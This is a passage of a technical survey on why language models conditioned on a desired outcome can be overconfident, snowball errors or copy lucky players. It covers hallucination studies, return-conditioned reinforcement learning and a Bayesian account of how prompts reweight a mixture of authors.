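Prompting a model to act as an expert without telling it what the expert knew can make it more confident without making it more accurate. In the lottery example, a prompt that narrowed the population to more careful agents made good choices more likely, but in the box game such a prompt would do harm. If the recorded players choose correctly 75% of the time, the model assigns probability 0.75 to winning a prize after it makes its own choice. If a prompt makes it imitate players who are always right,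 that probability rises to 1, while its real chance of a prize stays at 1/2.

The remedy also requires the prompt's writer to know the facts. When nobody knows them, a good prompt would have to lead the model to find them out or to say that it doesn't know.

### Hallucinations that snowball

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time, were often wrong, and then justified the wrong answer with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677.

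The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both models had therefore made claims that they would have rejected in another context.

Self-delusion explains part of this. No outside fact is needed to tell whether 9,677 is prime. But a person who writes "No" has usually worked it out first, whereas the model wrote "No" in a single step. The result of that working is the hidden variable θ. Once "No" is in the context, a predictor gives high probability to factors coming next. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question puts the working before the answer. This cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, to at most 10% on the prime questions and to at most 30% on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of those cases contained snowballed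 claims, because a mistake in the working had the same effect as a mistaken answer.

The account doesn't explain why GPT-4 chose false factors that it could recognise as false. Zhang and colleagues' more general explanation is that training teaches models to stay consistent with the text so far. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens learned associations between word sequences, which doesn't require the model to infer what a writer knew. Errors in the context could also make further errors more likely by suggesting a careless writer.

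Snowballing persists in larger models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers by open models from the Qwen3 family. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics would produce clusters of errors even without snowballing, but the effect remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

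Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, even though the ratio rose. Between the smallest model and the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim and, as inferred from the ratios, from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported one. The smaller improvement after an error is what one would expect if better prediction reduced ignorance but not self-delusion, although the other explanations of snowballing predict it too.

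### How models treat their own earlier text

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to testing self-delusion directly. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes hiding it. The first answer came from the model's own probabilities, so seeing it provided no new information.

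When the model's own answer was hidden and it received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When its answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer. Copying alone doesn't explain this, since on an easy task the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own.

So far, this is what we would expect from self-delusion. But when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect vanished, and the model changed the answer 33% of the time when shown it and 31% when it was hidden. An ideal reasoner would instead be swayed only by the other model's answer, since its own is not new evidence. The label would not have mattered if the model had treated all the words in its context as the same kind of evidence. Kumaran and colleagues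 attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. It might also be imitation, since people in conversation usually stand by what they have just said and a good predictor would reproduce that.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply than when it was in the user's message. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors.

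Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89%, although the word contains no information about the answer. Tsui traces the problem to post-training data, in which assistants almost never correct themselves. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the gap by 76%. Prompts can therefore make a model less likely to persist in its own errors in at least two ways, by supplying facts or by making a correction a more likely continuation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a third way, which is to have the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own output.

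Bandit problems test models on actions that contain no factual claims. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one arm appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards, much like the agents that conditioned on their own choices in the five-armed bandit. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it settled early on the best arm it had tried and left others untested.

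An agent may therefore settle on a bad arm because it explores too little, rather than because of self-delusion. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models permanently abandoned the best arm more often after training on bandit problems than before. If self-delusion were the main cause, training the models on the results of their own choices should have made this less common.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on finding its way through a grid that was fully visible at every step. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the model's reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning. Under the formal account, a model's own earlier text should add no evidence about a situation that is already fully described in the context. Supplying all the facts may therefore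 not be enough to stop a language model from following its own mistakes.

### What passive training can teach

Despite what the box game might suggest, a model trained only on records can learn to act well under uncertainty if the records contain the right kind of behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The expert in their training records began each task without knowing how five variables affected one another. It changed each variable in turn, observed the results, and then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

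A model trained only to imitate these records learned the whole strategy. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training data, but it did in the tests. The model discovered this link through its own experiments and used it to score close to the maximum.

This is compatible with the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, as Lampinen and colleagues say. The difference is that the second expert had no private information, so its actions depended only on what was already in the record. P(a | θ, record) is then the same for every θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so conditioning and intervening agree. The equivalent in the box game would be records of people who open a box without a tip and try the other one if they find the frog. A model trained on those records would correctly put the chance of a prize at one half.

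Human writing contains both kinds of record. In encyclopedias, people mostly state what they already know, while in laboratory notes and debugging logs they record how they found things out. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, on a task where it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could handle the third property if the examples included explanations or reasoning, but not if they showed only the actions and results.

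## Asking for a high score: cautious improvement and luck

In the box game, the recorded experts knew something that the model did not. In other tasks, nobody knows the outcome in advance, and some of the recorded successes are due to luck. A predictor conditioned on success then copies the choices of lucky players as well as skilful ones, as it did with the lottery tickets. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem closely because asking a predictor for a high score became a popular way to build agents in the early 2020s.

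### A target score as a prompt

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recorded games. They wrote each game as a sequence of triples, each containing the return (the total reward still to come), the state and the action. The model learned to predict each action from what came before it. To use the model as an agent, they set the first return to the score they wanted and let the model predict an action. They then lowered the target by any reward earned and had the model predict the next action. They described the desired return as "acting as a prompt for generation". Douglas and colleagues conditioned their models similarly, by fixing the first token to a value that marked the game as won.

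The method did well on the standard tests of the time. It averaged 74.7 on nine datasets from simulated robots, where an expert scores 100. CQL, a leading method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. But the new method did much worse than CQL on Qbert, one of four Atari games (15 against 104). The researchers also trained a model only on random walks through a graph, and it still produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible return. According to the paper's abstract, the model "simply outputs the optimal actions", but later work showed that this is not true in general.

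Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived the policy that such a model approaches with unlimited data. If G is the return and g is the target, then

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · p(G = g | s, a) / p(G = g | s)

Asking for a score of g applies Bayes' rule again, with "the score is g" in place of "the agent succeeds". Each action's prior probability is weighted by the chance that the action leads to that score. The result therefore still favours common actions, as in the lottery example, and assumes that later moves will be like the recorded players', as in the three-card game.

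### What makes a target work

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the agent comes close to its target under three assumptions:

- From every starting state, the recorded players reach the target score with probability at least α.
- The world is nearly deterministic. Each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- The target is consistent, which means that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

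If a task has H steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's average score falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

When ε is zero and the target is the best achievable score, the agent is optimal. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one recorded game in 1,000 reached the target (α = 0.001), the limit on the shortfall would be about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

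The size of ε relative to α matters because a nearly deterministic world is not enough if good results are rare. In one of their examples, no choice of target helps. There is a single decision and the score is either 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 recorded games would on average look like this:

| Action | Games | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 10% |

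Half of the winners took the good action, so an agent with a target of 1 takes it half the time and wins 50% of its games. The only other possible target is 0, which is worse, since just 10 of the 820 losers took the good action.

In the general version, recorded players take the good action with probability ε, and it wins with probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, outcomes become more predictable, but the good action becomes rarer at the same rate. At ε = 0.001, the best policy wins 99.9% of the time, but the agent still wins only 50%. Dividing by the prior would help here, as in the lottery example. With ε = 0.1, it would put 90% of the weight on the good action.

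Even without chance events, learning from a target score can require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game of H steps that begins with a choice between a good opening and a bad one. After the good opening, each reward is worth 1 and requires an action that recorded players chose only 10% of the time. After the bad opening, each reward is worth 0.5 and requires an action they chose half the time. A score of k takes k rewards after the good opening and 2k after the bad one, so the probabilities of reaching it are proportional to 0.1ᵏ and 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ, respectively.

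The agent chooses the bad opening 86% of the time when asked for a score of 2, and 99% of the time when asked for 5. Raising the target makes the choice worse until the target passes H/2, where H is the number of steps in the game. The bad opening can't earn that much, so the agent always opens well, but the recorded players reach such scores less than once in 10^(H/2) games. For a game of 20 steps, the data would need to contain about 10 billion games. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, needs only enough examples of each step.

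### Scores that came from luck

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how asking for a high score can lower the average score. One action yields 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, and another always yields 10. Everyone who scored 100 took the first action, so an agent with a target of 100 always takes it and averages 1. If the recorded players chose each action half the time, they averaged 5.5, so imitating them without a target would be better than asking for the highest score.

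A modest target can also fail. In an example from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, recorded players choose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. Among the players who scored 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble that can pay 1. An agent that asks for 1 therefore averages

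2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although it could earn 1 every time. No amount of data changes this.

Paster and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind reliably reaches a target only if conditioning on the target does not change how the environment behaves. A score of 1 fails this condition, because the gamble always paid off for the players who scored 1 but pays off only half the time for a new player. A target such as "a game in which the player took the safe action" meets it, because it contains no information about how a gamble turned out.

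Their method, ESPER, builds targets of this kind. It sorts recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each game's score with its group's average, so that a lucky win no longer looks like good play. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the best ESPER agent reached the goal 81% of the time, compared with 57% for an agent conditioned on ordinary scores and 70% for CQL. Increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not improve the agent that used ordinary scores.

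Yang and colleagues take a similar approach but learn a summary z of each game's future. They require that z add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and present action already provide. The summary can therefore describe what the player went on to do but not how lucky the player was. If this requirement holds exactly, the data match the environment, and the model learns perfectly, then the agent earns on average what the method predicts for the chosen z. To act, the agent samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest predicted return. They tested this with 1,000 samples on the problem in which no target helps. Ordinary conditioning still chose each action half the time, while their method found the better one.

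### Combining parts of different games

Removing luck doesn't help an agent with stitching, researchers' term for combining the good parts of different games. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two steps and three states, which we can picture as rooms. Some recorded players start in room A. Half of them go to room C, where they all leave by an exit with a reward of 0. Other players start in room B, go to room C and leave by an exit with a reward of 1. The records contain both the move from A to C and the exit with a reward of 1, but nobody who started in A ever scored, so the agent's behavior there is undefined for a target of 1. With a target of 0, the agent behaves like the recorded players from A and scores 0.

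Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, solve this by dropping the requirement that the target be consistent. At each step, their agent asks for the highest return that any recorded player obtained from the current state. In room C this is 1, so the agent takes the exit that gives a return of 1. In room A it is still 0, so the agent reaches C, and so succeeds, only half the time.

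An extended version of the method also relabels the records, crediting each game with the best return recorded from the states it passes through. The games that went from A to C now have a return of 1, so the agent goes to C every time and always succeeds. Liu and colleagues proved that, without chance events, H − 1 rounds of relabelling lead to the best policy that the data cover. These rounds resemble the repeated passes that corrected the first choice in the mountain race.

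On the nine robot datasets, their basic method scored a total of 602, while a standard method with the best of three fixed targets scored 524. Chance events remain a problem. In the example with a 1% chance of 100, the highest recorded return is 100, so this agent would gamble too. Liu and colleagues say that overcoming this limitation in theory is still an open problem.

### Why asking for success never lowers the success rate

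These failures might suggest that conditioning on a good outcome is a reckless way to choose actions. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that in its basic form it is the opposite. Suppose that a task ends in success or failure. Let V be the prior's success rate from some state, and let Q(a) be its success rate after action a. The goal-conditioned policy is then

p(a | R) = p(a) · Q(a) / V

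Conditioning exactly on success makes actions with above-average success rates more likely and those with below-average rates less likely. If the agent changed its choice in this way in only one state and then played as before, its success rate could not fall. The same is true in every later state, so exact conditioning on success never lowers the overall success rate.

Russo also worked out how much it helps. In every state, three quantities are equal:

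- the relative gain from the new choice, if later moves still come from the prior: (Σ p(a | R) · Q(a) − V) / V
- the size of the change in policy: Σ p(a) · ( p(a | R) / p(a) − 1 )²
- the influence of the action, meaning how much success depends on which action the prior happens to draw: (standard deviation of Q(a) / V)²

The second of these is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which, like the KL divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

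We can check this on the first move of the three-card game, where a diamond has a success rate of 1/4, a heart has 1/2, and V is 3/8. The goal-conditioned agent plays them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Followed by random play, this choice succeeds with probability 1/3 · 1/4 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 5/12, a relative improvement of 1/9 over V. The new probabilities are 2/3 and 4/3 of the original ones, so each ratio differs from 1 by 1/3, whose square is 1/9. The success rates each differ from V by 1/8, which is one third of V, and the square of one third is also 1/9.

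| Example | Success rates of the two actions | V | Goal-conditioned choice | All three quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly equal arms | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.5 | 49.5% and 50.5% | 0.0001 |
| First card | 1/4 and 1/2 | 3/8 | 33% and 67% | 1/9 |
| Lottery | 1 and 0.045 | 0.05 | 10% and 90% | 1.81 |

The actual improvement in the card game is larger than 1/9 because the agent also plays its later cards better. Its success rate rises from 3/8 to 2/3, a relative gain of 7/9. The identity treats the first card as if random play followed, and this assumption causes the incoherence. A policy can therefore be incoherent and still clearly improve on the prior.

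The first row of the table is Russo's example of how conditioning on success can fail. The prior pulls two arms equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After conditioning, the success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The winners pulled the two arms almost equally often, so a win is weak evidence of which arm is better.

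Russo proves that, in a task with many states, the goal-conditioned policy solves a trust-region problem, meaning that it improves as much as possible within a limited distance of the old policy. The improvement is calculated as if the agent still visited states as often as before. The distance is the χ² divergence, averaged over the states that successful runs visit. Training methods such as PPO have a similar aim, but researchers choose their limits by hand, whereas here the data determine the limit.

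The identity also provides a test that doesn't require running the new policy. Researchers can compare a model's action probabilities before and after conditioning on success. If the probabilities hardly differ, the improvement in each choice is small too.

The guarantee requires that the recorded actions depend only on what the record contains. The private-tip version of the lottery example violates this requirement. Suppose a newcomer who invests without a tip always fails. A newcomer who copied the recorded agents at random would succeed 4.5% of the time, always through lottery tickets. Conditioning on success raises the newcomer's chance of investing from 0.5% to 10%, which lowers their success rate to 4.1%.

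### Rare actions and high thresholds

Since no success rate is above 1, conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. In the lottery example V was 0.05, so the probability of investing rose by a factor of 20. If the prior succeeds half the time, an action that always succeeds can only double in probability, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A fairly successful agent therefore gains little from good actions that are rare in its data.

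The χ² divergence penalises large increases in rare actions more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose the prior policy takes an action once in a million times, and the new policy's divergence from it is limited to 1. The action's probability can then rise to about 0.1% if the limit is on the χ² divergence, or about 9.5% if it is on the KL divergence of the new policy from the prior.

Counting only high scores as successes can produce larger changes. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm is steady, with an average reward of 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, with an average reward of 0.5 and rewards that are often close to 0 or 1. The table shows a slightly simplified version, in which the steady arm's rewards follow Beta(18, 2) and every volatile arm's follow Beta(½, ½). The prior pulls every arm equally often.

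| What counts as success | Steady arm succeeds | Each volatile arm succeeds | Agent picks the steady arm | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Chance of success equals the payment | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the steady arm from the others better than the payments do. At 0.99, the agent favours the volatile arms because they are more likely to produce an extreme result, and it does worse than it would without conditioning. The same effect might explain the informal claim that exaggerated praise in a prompt backfires, if the most highly praised texts are less reliable than moderately praised ones.

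The second row of the table shows how Russo extends the guarantee to scores. After rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, Russo counts each game as a success with probability equal to its score. The success rate then equals the average score, so conditioning on success cannot lower the average. In the example with a 1% chance of 100, the gamble would count as a success 1% of the time and the sure 10 would count 10% of the time. The agent would take the sure 10 with probability 10/11 and average about 9.2, instead of the 1 it gets by asking for 100.

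This reconciles Russo's result with the earlier failures. Conditioning on success is safe when success is defined as the outcome the user wants. An exact or very high score is a substitute for that outcome, and conditioning on it can favour luck.

### What counts as luck in text

Russo points out that writing text is deterministic, since each action just appends a token. Luck can come only from outside, through a user's reply, a tool's output or a grader's verdict.

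If success depends only on the finished text, with no such luck involved, exact conditioning works perfectly. Choosing each token from its distribution given success amounts to drawing a whole text from among the successful ones, so every text produced this way succeeds. In the original three-card game, a coin toss decides every game that starts with a heart. Suppose instead that two of the four sequences starting with a heart always win and the other two always lose. Random players would have the same success rates as before, and the goal-conditioned agent would still start with a diamond only one time in three. But it would now win every game, because after a heart it would always complete a winning sequence.

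Incoherence does not harm a perfect predictor on tasks like this. If a prompt asking for a correct answer fails, the cause must be something else, such as errors in the model's predictions or wording that doesn't reliably indicate success.

Exact conditioning is very demanding, however. If a predictor is asked whether 9,677 is prime and conditions on its answer being right, it has to know whether the number is prime before it writes the first word. A model that can't work this out can predict the grader's verdict no better than a coin toss. Suppose that 20% of recorded answers to a four-way multiple-choice question come from careful reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are guesses and are right 25% of the time. Only 47% of the correct answers come from careful reasoning. A model that can't tell which answer is right, and learns only that these texts were successful, would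 guess more than half the time.

Unlike in the lottery example, better prediction narrows the gap here, because a model that can work out the right answer can give it without imitating lucky guessers. This qualifies the claim that the gap between predictor and policy does not depend on predictive accuracy, at least for tasks where the text alone determines whether an answer is right.

When a model interacts with users and tools, its score depends partly on luck, however good the model is. For example, an assistant's users might rate its answers from one to five stars. Plain answers always get four stars, while showy ones get five stars 40% of the time and one star otherwise, for an average of 2.6. If the two kinds are equally common in the data, asking the model for five stars produces only showy answers. Asking for at least four produces plain answers 71% of the time.

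Prediction errors weaken the guarantee further. For text, Russo proves that a model's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction error on successful texts, summed over all tokens. A total of 0.02 allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points, but an average excess of only 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 71 percentage points. This is a worst case, and the model may do much better on a long text, but small prediction errors are enough to leave a long task with almost no guarantee.

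## What a prompt changes: text as the work of many authors

Ordinary text is rarely labeled for success, so a prompt usually can't condition on success directly. Instead, it has to use words that are more common in successful texts than in others, and much of the information in those words is about who is writing. In the lottery example, a description that fitted all the careful investors and few of the ticket buyers was enough to make an agent mostly invest. To work out how much a prompt can achieve this way, researchers treat a body of text as a mixture of authors.

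### A mixture and its weights

Let z stand for everything about an author that affects the text, such as knowledge, aims and skill. Each kind of author has a weight w(z), which is its share of the corpus:

p(text) = Σ_z w(z) · p(text | z)

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and the predictor then blends what the different authors would write next:

w(z | prompt) ∝ w(z) · p(prompt | z)

p(next | prompt) = Σ_z w(z | prompt) · p(next | z, prompt)

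Any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture, so the first formula can't be wrong by itself. But it could be wrong to claim that the components behave like coherent authors, or that a model updates their weights on evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued for approximate versions of both claims and illustrated them with a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. That is about the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two sets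 are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author would then draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

The network could also imitate a particular type of author. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

For real models, Andreas cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, as expected if they were better at predicting what people usually say. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included truthful answers to unrelated questions raised the figure to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of these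 prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the change came from what they implied about the author. Because the professor's name and the sample answers were in the same prompt, we can't tell how much the name alone contributed.

### The three-card game with some experts

The card game shows what a change in the weights does to an agent's play. Suppose that a share q of the recorded players are experts who always play three diamonds, while the others play at random. Douglas and colleagues don't consider this version, but it follows from their rules. Experts always win and random players win three games in eight, so

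p(diamond | R) = (q + (1 − q)/8) / (q + 3(1 − q)/8)

As before, the goal-conditioned agent wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of its other games. The table's last column shows how much evidence a prompt must supply to raise the experts' share from 1% to the share in that row.

| Experts' share q | Recorded success rate after a first diamond | Agent's chance of a first diamond | Agent's success rate | Evidence needed |
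|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 35% | 68% | – |
| 10% | 39% | 49% | 74% | 3.5 bits |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 4.6 bits |
| 50% | 75% | 82% | 91% | 6.6 bits |
| 90% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 9.8 bits |

When experts make up a larger share q of the recorded players, more of the players who began with a diamond go on to complete the row, so the recorded success rate is closer to the agent's own. A prompt that raises q therefore reduces incoherence, but some remains as long as the mixture includes random players.

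An agent that always chose the card with the higher recorded success rate would respond more abruptly. The two openings have equal recorded success rates when the share q is 20%. Below 20%, the agent always starts with a heart and wins half its games, and above 20%, it always starts with a diamond and wins every game. A small change to a prompt could therefore make a large difference near this threshold and none elsewhere.

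### How much evidence a prompt contains

Evidence is easiest to count in odds. An expert share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a prompt multiplies the odds by how much more likely experts are to have written it:

new odds = old odds × p(prompt | expert) / p(prompt | other)

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. Raising the experts' share from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, which takes about 6.6 bits.

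A bare claim of expertise usually falls well short of this. If experts' texts contain such a claim ten times as often as other people's, it supplies 3.3 bits of evidence. The odds become 10 to 99, which raises the experts' share to only about 9% and the agent's success rate from 68% to 74%. Repeating the claim in other words adds little, because an author who has made it once is likely to make it again whether or not it is true. If unskilled writers make the claim as often as experts do, it provides no evidence of expertise.

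Asking for success is also evidence that the author is an expert, but it is weak evidence in this game. Experts win every game and random players win three in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8/3, or about 1.4 bits.

A record of play is stronger evidence. An expert always plays three diamonds, while a random player does so one time in eight, so each such game in the prompt provides three bits of evidence for an expert. Three such games raise the experts' share from 1% to 84%. A single heart would rule out an expert, because experts never play one.

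The same arithmetic suggests why writing a passage in an expert's manner might work better than claiming to be an expert. If each word gave only a tenth of a bit on average, 66 words would be enough to reach 50%. But the user has to be able to write such a passage, and their mistakes would count as evidence too. If the user knows the facts an expert would have relied on, stating them is more direct, as in the box game.

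Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of count into a general bound. They split a model's distribution into two components:

P = α · P₁ + (1 − α) · P₂

Their concern was bad behaviour that a model rarely shows, but the algebra is the same for any behaviour. They make two assumptions. Each further sentence drawn from P₁ must supply, on average, more than β units of evidence for P₁ over P₂, however long the text already is. (The units come from natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69 of them.) And P₁ must keep to its characteristic behaviour whatever the prompt. Then there is a prompt of

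(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, to within ε of a level that P₁ is sure to reach.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, the bound grows slowly as a component gets rarer. Making a component a hundred times rarer adds 4.6/β sentences. If we treat each recorded card game as a sentence, β is about 2.1. With an initial expert share of 1% and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to four games, which would raise the experts' share to 98%.

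The proof builds its prompt by sampling from P₁, which a user cannot normally do. Nobody knows how to extract the true components from a language model, so for their experiments Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a model to show the behaviour and used it as a stand-in.

### Worked examples and what separates them

Language models can often do a new case of a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a mixture in which z is a "concept" that runs through a whole document. One such concept is the style of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that pairs names with nationalities makes this concept more likely than others, so the model completes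 the last pair with a nationality.

Their theorem makes the following main assumptions:

- The model has learned the training distribution exactly.
- Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept determines how it moves.
- The concept behind the prompt occurs in training, and nothing in the prompt is impossible under it.
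- The separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than under another.
- Each example in the prompt starts in roughly the way that text after a separator starts in training.

The ratio of a wrong concept's weight to the right concept's starts at the ratio of their prior weights. After n examples, it has been multiplied by exp(n · r), where r is the average, per example, of the log of the wrong concept's likelihood divided by the right one's. If r is negative for every wrong concept, the right concept's share of the weight approaches 1 as n grows, and the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one.

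r is not obviously negative, because a list of examples is an unnatural document. Biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Each jump can count as evidence against the right concept, so the theorem requires the evidence for that concept within an example, summed over its tokens, to exceed the possible loss at the example's boundaries. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per boundary.

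Earlier we saw that separators and layout could change accuracy greatly, even though they seem to reveal little about who is writing. In this model, they can matter by making the prompt resemble another kind of document. The theory doesn't predict how large the effect should be in a real language model.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when the training data contained only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one setting, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, which the researchers attributed to the prompt's distracting layout. Even small networks trained on a clean mixture therefore show some of the prompt sensitivity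 seen in large language models.

### Why the best prompt may look odd

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best prompt is often not a typical sample of the desired text, even for a perfect Bayesian predictor. Suppose that every training sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time, and we want the predictor to act like the second. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds of the second coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A typical run of ten flips from the second coin, with seven heads, multiplies the odds by about 340, while ten heads multiply them by about 276,000. The best ten-flip prompt is therefore all heads, which the second coin would rarely produce.

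A prompt has to distinguish the desired source from the alternatives in the training data. Someone who doesn't know the alternatives can't tell which prompt does this best, and users of a large language model don't know most of its training data.

Wenliang and colleagues found the same effect when agents differed in skill. In their two-armed bandit problem, the recorded agents ranged from random players to experts using Thompson sampling. The prompt showed eight pulls by one agent, and the predictor then had to play 300 rounds on a new bandit at the same level of skill. They tried every possible prompt, and the best ones kept to the more rewarding arm with almost no exploration. Real expert demonstrations led to lower rewards and had to be four times as long to match the best prompt's results. This is probably because an expert tries both arms at first, which looks much like random play in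 a short record.

The search is harder still with real language models. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on film reviews, then looked for the prompts that best helped the models predict positive or negative reviews. The best prompt did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews. They needed about 1,700 reviews to have an even chance of identifying it, whereas published methods for optimising prompts typically use around 200 examples.

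### What no prompt can select

All these methods reweight sources that the training data already contain. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) asks when reweighting is enough. With enough capacity and training, a predictor trained on sequences from many tasks approaches the ideal Bayesian predictor for that mixture. If the target is a single task with positive probability in training, some sufficiently long prompt makes the predictor nearly optimal for it.

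Suppose the training data come from coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. After L flips with h heads, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(L + 2). Suppose we want it to imitate a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails gives the right probability, 1/5, but one more head would raise it to 1/3. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 1/5, and one more head would raise it only to about 0.21. The prompt therefore has to produce the right estimate and contain enough evidence to keep it stable.

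Genewein and colleagues describe two kinds of target that a prompt may be unable to reach:

- A mixture of tasks. Suppose each new sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal chances. The ideal predictor for this target considers only those two coins. No series of flips can put a predictor trained on all coins into that state, because a balanced series makes it favour coins near 50%.
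- A task that calls for behaviour unlike anything in training. No amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero.

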